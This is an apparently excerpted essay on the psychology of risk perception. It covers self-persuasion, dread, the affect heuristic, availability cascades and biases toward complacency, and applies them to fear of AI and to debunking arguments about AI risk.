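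The seven-point gap is far smaller than the model's jump from 5% to 30%, and it is between two groups that had moved in opposite directions. The standardised effect was also only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive issues, or that journals may have favoured striking results. But the debaters had only fifteen minutes with a randomly assigned side, while a worrier may spend months on a side he chose himself.

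The size of the shift also varied widely by topic. The gap in factual beliefs was about 0.58 standard deviations on a motion to fund geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) instead of trying to mitigate climate change, and about 0.05 on a motion that developing countries should prioritize technologies such as 5G over farming and manufacturing. Estimates for single motions are imprecise, but the spread is a good reason not to apply a figure from one technology to another.

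The debaters' arguments were lopsided in the way the model assumes, but much less so. On average, they thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. One-sided recall therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though only a small part for factual beliefs. This fits what Booth and Sharma found among anxious students. Koehler's proposal that people treat a claim as true while they work on it might explain some of the rest, but nobody tested it at the competitions.

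The debate did not undo the shift. After an hour of hearing both sides, debaters could list more arguments for their opponents than before, yet the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points and the gap in confidence had grown slightly, to about 8. Most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as the others but were just as biased in their confidence. Judges who answered the same factual questions and had no side to defend had a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with just under 66% for the debaters. Expertise could explain some of that difference, since the judges were experienced at both debating and evaluating debaters.

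There is some evidence that people start to persuade themselves as soon as they expect to persuade others. *Persuasion and Self-Persuasion* (2020), an account by two of the same researchers, describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well were more confident that they had. The experiment was about people's opinions of themselves, not about danger, but if the result generalises, the father would have started to become more certain while he was planning what to say to the other parents.

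The same process should work for hope. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that sellers come to believe in what they sell, and cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into poorly performing funds they earned commission for recommending. They suggest the same of start-up founders, who have to win over investors, but acknowledge that this goes beyond their data and that other explanations are possible. A founder who spends every week telling investors that her product is safe gets more practice at arguing than the father does at his school meeting, and she has more to lose by changing her mind.

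### How often recorded worries come true

If worriers persuade themselves that bad events are likely, their predictions should fail more often than they expect. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman tested this in *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020). They asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder to record their worries when prompted over 10 days, and tracked the outcomes over a 30-day period. Independent raters coded the records, and 91.4% of the predictions did not come true. The most common result for an individual was that none came true.

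The participants overestimated their worries, because their own estimates were much higher than the rate at which the worries came true. The percentage that came true doesn't show this by itself, since someone who had given every worry a 9% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The participants' estimates also depended on how the researchers asked for them. LaFreniere told Sloat, in *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*, that some people's gut feeling put a worry at 85% while their rational estimate was zero. A person can evidently hold both estimates at once, so it helps to ask which one they are giving when they make an anxious forecast.

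One objection is that the harms didn't happen because the participants worried and took precautions, which would be the preparedness paradox on a small scale. LaFreniere replies that participants came to see their worries as illogical and "for nothing", but this relies on the participants' own judgment, which could have been wrong.

The 91.4% figure is a poor guide to fears about technology. LaFreniere and Newman studied only 29 people, all with a disorder defined by excessive worry. Their worries concerned their own lives, and most could be checked within weeks. A new technology may take decades to do damage, and the people who warn about it may have considerable expertise and no anxiety disorder. The study also counted only the worries people wrote down, so it did not measure how often something bad happened that a participant had never thought of. Even if the figure did apply, it would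 hardly be reassuring, because 8.6% of the feared harms would still come true, more than twice the 4% break-even point in the earlier example.

### Telling discovery from self-persuasion

People also find real dangers by thinking hard about what could go wrong. Government Executive's *The Upside of Pessimism* (2014) describes the "defensive pessimists" studied by the psychologist Julie Norem. They imagine a string of failures, work out how to prevent each one, and end up better prepared and less anxious. In three studies, Davey, Hampton and colleagues (1992) separated worrying from general anxiety. They found that worrying was correlated with looking for information and trying to solve the problem, while anxiety was correlated with low confidence in solving problems and a tendency to see events as threats. These correlations count against treating worry as a malfunction, though they don't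 show that worrying makes people better at solving problems. An engineer who lists the ways a bridge could fail is asking the same "what if" as the father, and her question is useful.

The father's search for reasons is evidence only if it could have come out differently. If he would think of four alarming reasons in an evening whether or not the chatbot was dangerous, then having thought of them is no evidence that it is. He could instead put a set of questions to the chatbot that a troubled teenager might ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous chatbot would give a harmful answer in 60% of such trials and a safe chatbot would in 5%. A harmful answer would multiply his odds that the chatbot is dangerous by 12, raising his estimate from 5% to 39%. If there was no harmful answer, his estimate would fall to about 2%.

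Before he runs the trial, he should expect a harmful answer about 8% of the time. His two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 5%, which is his starting estimate. This holds for any search by someone who updates correctly, because if he could predict that the evidence would raise his estimate on average, he should have raised it already. If a worrier knows before he sits down to think that he will almost certainly get up more frightened, his thinking is not working as a test. The same is true of a founder's safety reviews if they always leave her more confident.

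The debates suggest a second check, which is to ask what the father would have concluded if he had started from the other side. Debaters were randomly assigned to defend or attack geoengineering, with the same motion and the same 15 minutes to prepare, so the difference in their beliefs came from the assignment. If a week of arguing that the chatbot was safe would have made the father equally sure of that, his certainty reflects which side he took. The harmful answer would not depend on his side, because his neighbour could type in the same questions and see it too.

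Neither check helps much if the fear is too vague to be proved wrong. Hirsch, Beale and colleagues (2019), in *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, describe having patients write down what they fear in concrete terms and then record what happened, because worriers tend not to notice when things turn out well. No number of uneventful evenings would disprove the father's fear that "the chatbot will be bad for her," but if he wrote "It will give her dangerous advice before the summer," he would have to notice if that turned out to be false. If the harm would happen only once, or thirty years from now, the result would come too late to be useful. He can then test only the steps that should come first, such as whether the chatbot gives harmful answers at all.

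## Why unfamiliar technologies alarm people, and how alarm spreads

The father who worried about his daughter's chatbot probably drives her to school without much thought, although cars kill many children every year. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people more than others that do more damage. Most of their surveys measure individuals' fears, but people usually hear about a new technology's dangers from someone else, so a full explanation must also cover how alarm spreads.

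### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. It covered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants scored the risk of each, giving the least risky a 10 and the rest proportionate scores, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine scales, such as how new the risk was, how well scientists understood it, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

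The answers on the nine scales overlapped so much that two dimensions could summarise them, as Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) explain in *What makes risk acceptable?*, a replication of the survey. *Dread* is highest for risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. *Unknown risk* is highest for risks that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. In later work, such as Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread also included lack of control and an unequal division of risks and benefits.

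The researchers also compared people's risk scores with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which they had for 25 of the 30 items. *Rating the Risks* reports that experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to the estimates. But the researchers could predict the scores of League members and students almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, together with their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one. So lay people did take deaths into account, but they were working partly from different numbers.

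For nuclear power, by contrast, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in the coming year. That figure excludes later deaths, for example from cancer, but there would have to be a great many of them to reach the numbers many respondents expected.

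The evidence that unfamiliarity alarms people is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, attributes widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty. In the 1978 survey, though, perceived risk correlated clearly with dread (0.64) and hardly at all with newness (0.05).

The replication, with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, had mixed results. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, each one-point increase in newness was associated with a risk score about 14 points higher (the highest score, for handguns, was 77). But people saw items that scored high on the overall unknown dimension as less risky. Handguns, smoking and police work are dangerous in ways everybody understands. Neither result is very secure, because the study used only 30 items and nine overlapping scales.

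In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both the dread and unknown dimensions. By 2013 it ranked only tenth on the unknown dimension, but people still rated it riskier than anything else on the list of 30 except handguns, so familiarity had evidently not removed the dread. The list also dates from the 1970s, which makes it a poor test of how people react to a technology in its first few years. Even nuclear power, which people in 2013 rated the newest item, came out near the middle of the scale from new to old.

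### The affect heuristic

People may judge a technology's risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about it, such as dread. This is called the *affect heuristic*. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* describes it as a mental shortcut that can be easier than weighing pros and cons or searching memory for examples, especially when the question is complex.

The idea came from a 1994 finding by Ali Alhakami and Slovic that the riskier people thought a technology was, the less benefit they tended to see in it. But among technologies in common use, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more beneficial, because people seldom keep using something that is both dangerous and useless.

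Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested the explanation with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In the first, some people had to answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse link grew stronger. In the second, people read information meant to change how favourably they felt about a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were high judged its risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks, and those who read that its risks were high judged its benefits to be lower.

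Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two well-powered studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit for three technologies. Stressing a technology's benefits seems to make people think it safer but, contrary to prediction, telling them that it had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

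Some of these people may have been reasoning rather than following a feeling. A reader who learns that a nuclear plant produces cheap, reliable power might infer that competent people run it and that accidents are rare. The time-pressure result counts against this explanation, because people in a hurry should draw fewer such inferences. The two surveys of 30 technologies are weaker evidence against it. Different people judged the risks and the benefits in those surveys, so no one person's feelings could influence both, and the average scores showed no significant link.

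The heuristic can distort a decision because the same feeling affects both the estimated probability of harm and the estimated cost of a precaution. The earlier precaution, which cost 2 and halved a loss of 100, was worth taking if the harm was more than 4% likely. If the true probability is 3%, it is not worthwhile. But someone who dislikes the technology might put the probability at 3.5%. He might also put the cost at 1.6, because part of the cost is the benefit that people give up, and he sees less good in the technology. His break-even point then falls to 3.2%, and he takes the precaution. Neither mistake would have changed his decision on its own. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistakes and skip a precaution he needs.

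### How the public and experts see AI

Surveys about AI find a similar trade-off. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raise living standards. People thought many of the scenarios likely, but often saw high risk and little benefit in them. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people valued the scenarios, with benefit counting for more than risk. The paper also cites Alessandro and colleagues (2024), who found that people saw less social value in AI when they saw more social risk in it.

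The 96.4% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it describes averages over roughly 230 people per scenario, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. Participants also rated risk separately from likelihood, and likelihood had no significant relationship to overall value. A person could, for example, rate the statement that AI would see humans as a threat as both very risky and very unlikely. High risk scores in this survey are therefore poor evidence that people overestimate the probability of harm.

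*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. They also thought the study's scenarios were more likely to happen, which is evidence against the idea that the public fears AI because it overestimates what AI will be able to do.

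Ignorance doesn't fully explain the gap either. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which technically competent people trusted AI more, but also one by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk. Experts may also be biased, since researchers who spend years on AI have reasons to hope it turns out well. In other fields, experts sometimes see more risk than the public does, as health experts tend to with smoking and obesity.

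### Losses that are easy to picture

The things a new technology threatens already exist, while many of its benefits don't yet. A translator who hears about AI can picture the clients she might lose, but she can't picture a job that nobody has invented. Similarly, critics of IVF could imagine one child with a birth defect far more vividly than 13 million ordinary childhoods.

New harms can be just as hard to picture as new benefits. Someone in 1900 who tried to list the dangers of the motor car might have thought of frightened horses and missed leaded petrol. People can most easily picture losing something they know, which favours keeping things as they are.

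The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this preference *status quo bias* in 1988. In their experiments, people were more likely to choose an investment when the question described it as one they already held. One likely cause is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If losses count double, a change that brings gains of 80 and losses of 50 seems harmful overall, because the losses count as 100. Preferring the present arrangement can also be sensible, because switching can take time, effort and money, and people know from experience how the present arrangement works. Philosophers have proposed the reversal test to distinguish the bias from these good reasons.

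People also underestimate how much they will adapt. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how they would feel if they were denied tenure, and compared their answers with the feelings of people who had been denied it. The professors expected to be unhappier than those people were. Someone imagining life with a disruptive technology may similarly picture the first bad month and assume it will last.

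Societies adapt too, partly by making the technology safer. In the 1978 survey, half of all judgements were that an activity or technology should be safer, and 40% were that its present risk was acceptable. By 2013 the shares were 26% and 66%. The two samples differed, so the comparison is rough. Fox-Glassman and Weber think people had grown used to many of the items and that many had also become less dangerous. Smoking rates, for example, fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011.

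A forecaster who ignores such improvements will overestimate the eventual harm. Some improvements, though, happen because people heed warnings, which then look exaggerated in hindsight (the preparedness paradox). Spray cans became less harmful after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a warning about those chemicals in 1978 would have been right.

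Getting used to a technology can also hide the harm it does. In *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (1996) remembers wiggling his toes under an X-ray machine in a shoe shop in the 1940s while his mother and the salesman looked on. In 1944 doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays. Decades later, researchers found that this treatment causes thyroid cancer.

### From one worried parent to a worried public

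When the father warns the other parents at school, they may take his worry as evidence. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how this can grow into an *availability cascade*. A public claim about a danger makes the danger easier to think of and so more plausible. As more people repeat the claim, it becomes more plausible still. Some repeat it because they assume that the others know something, while others have private doubts but repeat it anyway because they don't want to seem careless or uncaring.

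A simple model shows how a cascade can go wrong even when everybody reasons well. Suppose the parents have no initial leaning and speak in turn about whether the chatbot is dangerous. Each has some weak evidence of her own, which has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. If the first two parents both say "dangerous", the third should agree with them even if her own evidence points to "safe", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after her. Nobody's evidence counts any more except that of the first two. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the next pair decides in the same way. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

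0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31.

If several hundred parents had each written down a judgment based only on their own evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right. In the same model, parents could just as easily reassure one another into ignoring a real danger.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked in *The Social Amplification of Risk* why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. In their framework, news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, any of whom may play it up or down. The public's reaction can then bring lawsuits, new rules or a fall in property prices, which make further news.

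The framework also allows for hazards that get too little attention, as radiation did in Mazur's example. Between 1917 and 1924 about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch and clock faces with radium, shaping their brushes on their tongues. By 1931 eighteen had died. Harrison Martland, who studied them, warned that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton could kill. Dial painting changed, but doctors went on expanding their use of X-rays, even for acne. Because Kasperson and colleagues' framework can describe both this inattention and a panic, it is a poor guide to which will happen next.

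Fear of radiation spread in the 1950s. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a movement against nuclear testing grew on the political left. Around the same time, conservatives protested against fluoride in drinking water. The two movements had almost no members in common, but both warned of invisible poisons that distant authorities were forcing on people. Mazur thinks most Americans learned from these protests, and from the news coverage of them, to worry about tiny doses before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962.

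Concern about low-level radiation faded after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and returned in the late 1960s with the protests against nuclear power stations. This suggests that fear followed the protests more than the science, although the treaty also stopped the two countries from adding to the fallout. Scientific knowledge also mattered. An international commission tightened its radiation limits in 1956 as leukaemia rose among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. But Mazur points out that knowledge alone isn't enough to make people worry, since many people still smoke.

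Mazur also proposed that the amount of news coverage matters more than its slant. Even a balanced report may increase opposition, because readers remember that there is a danger to argue about. The idea is hard to test, since worried readers also lead editors to run more stories. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies of AI coverage. Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that three decades of coverage in the *New York Times* were more positive than negative, and Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) found more coverage and more negative headlines after the launch of ChatGPT. If Mazur is right, the extra coverage would have raised concern even without the change in tone.

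The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) described a longer cycle, in which each generation repeats much the same worry about a new technology, such as radio, television, video games or social media. The technology becomes popular with young people and adults grow concerned. Politicians feel pressure to act and turn to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and good evidence takes years to gather. By the time they have some, the public has moved on to a newer technology and the cycle starts again. On this account, the end of a panic is weak evidence that the fear was wrong, because people may have lost interest before anyone found out whether it was right.

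### Who gains from alarm and who gains from doubt

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately start or feed a cascade. Alarm can bring donations to campaigners, readers to newspapers, votes to politicians and grants to researchers. Doubt about a danger can be worth even more to a company facing regulation or lawsuits. Tobacco firms, for example, spent decades encouraging doubt that smoking causes cancer. An AI company could profit from both alarm and reassurance, because reassurance helps it avoid strict rules and a warning that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product.

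According to Mazur, both sides in the fallout debate distorted the facts. Supporters of testing, such as the physicist Edward Teller, exaggerated its benefits and played down its risks, and opponents did the opposite. The chemist Linus Pauling, the opponents' most influential scientist, claimed that each series of tests releasing 10 megatons of fission products might kill 100,000 people.

Supporters of fluoridation portrayed their opponents as cranks so successfully that few neutral commentators took the opposing arguments seriously. Yet when American medical and dental associations were endorsing fluoridation in 1951, the safety data were little more than crude comparisons between towns. Mazur doubts that regulators would have accepted such data in the 1990s, although by then better evidence supported fluoridation. A cautious scientist in 1951 could have made a reasonable judgement from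 the evidence available and still ended up on the losing side.

A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a financial or political interest in it, but that interest does not make the claim false. People benefit from both alarm and doubt, so pointing to the other side's motives rarely settles whether a technology is dangerous.

### What the public may mean by risk

Slovic has argued that lay people have a broader idea of risk than experts, one that includes legitimate concerns experts leave out. Suppose mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill 100 people a year. The climbers chose the danger and enjoy the climbing, while the plant's neighbours never agreed to it, can't protect themselves and may get none of the profit. Someone who calls the plant riskier may know that the death tolls are equal. If her judgement includes fairness, consent and control, her disagreement with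 the experts' estimate is not an error.

The classic surveys pose a problem for this defence, because their instructions told people to consider the risk of dying. But that phrase is ambiguous. The experts evidently took it to mean total deaths, while lay people may have thought of the danger to each participant. Mountain climbing can be far more dangerous per person than swimming and still kill fewer people in total, because few people climb and millions swim. Lay groups did rate climbing as much riskier than the experts did, and swimming as less risky. Some of their apparent mistakes may therefore have come from reading the question differently, though that would not explain the fear of nuclear power.

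People also don't necessarily want action on the risks they rate highest. In 2013 people gave handguns the highest risk score, but on average they considered the current level of risk about acceptable. Those who had rated the risks scored motor vehicles well below handguns, yet wanted motor vehicles to be nearly eight times safer.

Differences in values can explain why people judge the same risk differently, but they cannot justify factual errors. People who expected 100,000 deaths in a bad year for nuclear power were making a factual estimate, and the unfairness of the risk could not make it correct. For AI, disagreements about facts and values are harder to separate. Brauner and colleagues found that the public and the experts assessed AI that makes medical diagnoses similarly, but differed over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. The public may expect more wrongful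 verdicts than the experts do, or may object to a machine as judge however accurate it is. Researchers could find out by asking people whether they would accept an AI judge that made fewer mistakes than a human one.

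## Biases towards complacency, and what a charge of bias can prove

Dread, vivid stories and one-sided recall can make people fear a new technology too much. Other biases make people fear it too little, and one person can easily have both kinds. This is a problem for critics who explain fear of AI by its psychology, because they could explain calm about AI the same way.

### Dangers nobody has experienced

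How people learn about a rare event affects how much weight they give it. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues had people choose between gambles. Some people read the odds, while others learned them by trying each gamble and watching the results. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and those who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. This is partly because someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that happens one time in ten.

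This helps explain why people overrate some rare dangers and ignore others. Yudkowsky cites research from the 1970s in which people greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes, and their errors closely followed what newspapers chose to report. Yet people on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when subsidies push its price far below fair value. Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they treat the worst flood they have recently seen as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can strengthen this mistake by stopping small floods. People then take fewer precautions, and the occasional large flood does so much harm that average yearly damage rises.

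Nobody has experienced human extinction, so a person who judges AI by her own uneventful use of it may underrate that risk, while someone who reads about the risk every day may overrate it. A long run of good results is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Yudkowsky describes a bet that pays $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. It loses $10.20 per round on average, but someone who played 30 rounds would have a 55% chance of winning them all. Davies and Roy-Stang apply the idea to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) and warn that a series of beneficial systems could look like a stable trend until a disaster. A safe technology would produce the same series, but 30 harmless releases in a row are only 1.8 times as likely with a safe technology as with one that has a 2% chance of disaster at each release.

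### Insensitivity to scale

People also respond weakly to the size of a harm. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, and people offered only four times as much. Some of the gap between risk and payment is reasonable, since a household's budget does not grow with the danger.

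The gap can still change a decision. In the earlier example, the break-even probability was 4% for a loss of 100 and 0.4% for a loss of 1,000. If concern grew as slowly as it did in the water study, the larger loss would feel about 1.65 times as bad as the smaller one. A person who went by that feeling wouldn't act until the probability reached about 2.4%, six times the break-even level.

The same insensitivity can make people overestimate small harms. People were willing to pay 4 cents a bird to save 2,000 birds, but less than a twentieth of a cent a bird to save 200,000. Similarly, someone could worry too much about a chatbot that insults its users and too little about one that helps a terrorist.

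### Optimism, control and other people's calm

*Optimism bias* is people's tendency to think they are less at risk than their peers of things such as cancer, divorce or a car accident. People are similarly optimistic when they plan. Students in a study that Yudkowsky cites took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case forecast. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that people working on AI safety could make the same mistake and fail to have the most important measures ready in time. But they also report that optimism and pessimism can coexist and vary widely between people, so they draw no general conclusion about which prevails.

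Developers may have further reasons to feel safe. People tend to think they have more control over events than they do, and Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that stress and competition worsen this illusion, which would make it a particular danger for companies racing to release a product. Familiarity may also make developers feel safer. Bornstein (1989) reviewed 208 experiments and found that repeated exposure to things reliably makes people like them more, so an engineer might warm to a system simply by working with it every day. Software teams also tend to persist with a failing approach once they have invested in it. Applying these findings to AI developers is still conjecture, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments to test whether the biases they list affect judgements about AI as they predict.

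Other people's calm is reassuring too. In the 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. When people waited alone, 75% reported it. When three waited together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. The figure would have been 98% if each had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a person alone. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real participant reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that something similar happens with the risk of extinction, as people look around to see whether anyone else is alarmed while trying to seem calm themselves.

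### When reassurance pays

People who profit from a technology have a motive to believe it is safe. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Yudkowsky cites, suggests that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a conclusion they welcome, but whether it *compels* them to believe one they don't. Knowledge may worsen this double standard. Taber and Lodge (2000) found that students who knew more about politics were more prone to it, because they had more to say against arguments they disliked.

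A double standard can ruin a good test. In the earlier example, a dangerous chatbot gave a harmful answer in 60% of trials and a safe one in 5%. Suppose the company's staff accept any clean result, but blame a harmful answer on a badly worded question and try again, for up to five trials. If the trials are independent, a dangerous chatbot will end up with a clean result 92% of the time. Each decision to try again might be defensible by itself, but a clean result obtained this way should lower a 5% estimate of the probability that the chatbot is dangerous only to 4.6%, whereas a clean result from a single trial with no retries allowed would lower it to about 2%.

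### The argument from bias

Several critics have used psychology to argue that people should worry less about AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it with suspicion because it is different. He attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by how little people know about what future AIs will be like. In a blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he adds that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

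In the 2017 Quillette essay *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist gave an evolutionary version of the argument. Early humans who found a stranger's tracks or tools did well to be wary, because strangers often attacked. The psychologist argues that people today extend that wariness to any unfamiliar mind, which is why they imagine that aliens want to conquer them and ghosts want to hurt them.

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng points to incentives instead. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he writes that alarm can help a company burden its rivals with regulation, impress investors with the power of its product, or sell services to firms that must comply with new rules. He has also seen people give mild warnings, enjoy the attention and become more alarmist. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

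Turned into a case against worrying, these explanations have the same structure, which philosophers call a *debunking argument*:

1. Some process, such as distrust of strangers or a wish for attention, causes people to fear AI.
2. That process would cause the fear whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. The fear is therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous.
4. People should therefore stop worrying about AI.

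Neither Hanson nor Ng relies on this argument alone. Hanson offers economic reasons for thinking that AI will be fairly safe, and Ng grants that people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

### Does bias cause the fear?

There is little evidence for the first step. The examples of aliens and ghosts make the evolutionary story plausible, but the psychologist reports no test of whether people who are warier of strangers are also more afraid of AI. A reader of Hanson's blog replied that he and his friends welcome new technologies in general and fear only AI more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky's history does not fit a fear of change either. At first AI gave him "not the least anxiety", because he expected larger benefits from it than from any other technology, and he began to worry only after working through the problems in detail. But people are poor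 judges of their own motives, and Hanson does have some evidence. Most people who responded to him thought that future humans would share their values far more than AIs would, but he found that they could say little about why.

The incentives Ng describes explain what people say in public more easily than what they believe. The debating experiments suggest that incentives can also affect belief, since people who argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it. But incentives cannot account for worriers who gain nothing by speaking.

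In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide the best overview of the reasons people give. They used AI language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features many scientists and technologists. On the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They paired each pessimist's argument with each optimist's and looked for the *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

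| What the root disagreement was about | Average share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| Present facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and over whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that this record concerns failures that left someone alive to learn from them. (The two did not debate each other. Koçak and colleagues compared separate interviews.)

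These results count against the idea that only temperament divides the two camps, but they cannot refute it. Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people expressed and make no claim about why anyone holds them. A guest who distrusts strange minds, or one who owns shares in an AI company, could give a well-organised causal argument. The study also relied on language models for the classification, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and both accepted 196 without reservation.

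### Would the fear arise anyway?

Even if a bias causes fear of AI, the second step holds only if the bias would produce that fear just as readily when there is no danger. If it produces fear more often when the danger is real, the fear is still evidence of danger, though weaker.

Suppose a person puts the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 10%, and then hears that the public is alarmed. How far she should raise her estimate depends on how often the public would be alarmed in each case. (The figures are for illustration.)

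| Chance of alarm if the technology is dangerous | Chance of alarm if it is safe | Her estimate after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The alarm is worthless as evidence only in the last row. In the middle row the public is easily alarmed, but its alarm is still some evidence. A lack of alarm would have been stronger evidence, and should have lowered her estimate to about 3%.

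The evolutionary story fits the middle row better than the last. According to Quillette's psychologist, wariness should grow with the capability of the unknown mind, so the tracks of twenty people should be scarier than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon scarier than a fishing pole. Such a fear responds to something relevant to danger. The psychologist's better objection is that AI differs from a hostile tribe because engineers choose its goals. We can't tell from the history of human fear whether engineers can do that, so we would need evidence about AI itself.

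### Back to the earlier estimate

If the first two steps hold and the fear is worthless as evidence, the third step follows but the fourth does not. The woman in the table returns to 10%, her estimate before she heard about the alarm, and has no reason to go to zero. At 10%, she should still take a precaution that breaks even at 4%.

If the same bias had produced her original 10%, she would need a new starting point, such as a base rate. As with IVF, the reference class might give her 20% or 2%. The record of failed fears about other technologies might lower the figure, but that would be a separate argument needing its own evidence.

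A charge of bias also doesn't refute the arguments for the danger. A proof is equally good whether the mathematician who wrote it was frightened or calm, and anyone can check it. Yudkowsky advises people who suspect a psychological error to first find the factual errors it has led to, because if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. He warns that every true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit some known bias.

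A charge of bias has more force when a listener has to take something on trust. If an expert says that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and gives no reasons that others can check, her motives and habits of thought are relevant, because her judgement is all she has offered. Bias can also affect which arguments reach the listener, as the worried father's one-sided memory did. He could correct for that by looking for the reasons he had missed, but not by discarding the ones he remembered.

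In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed Hanson's charge in three steps: people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, seize property or create a worthless future; AIs are in fact no more likely to do so; the extra fear is therefore arbitrary prejudice. Carlsmith observed that the argument depends on the second step. If Bob likes murder and other people don't, then Bob is different, and fearing him is not prejudice. The accusation of othering therefore assumes that AIs are no more dangerous than humans, so it cannot help settle whether they are.

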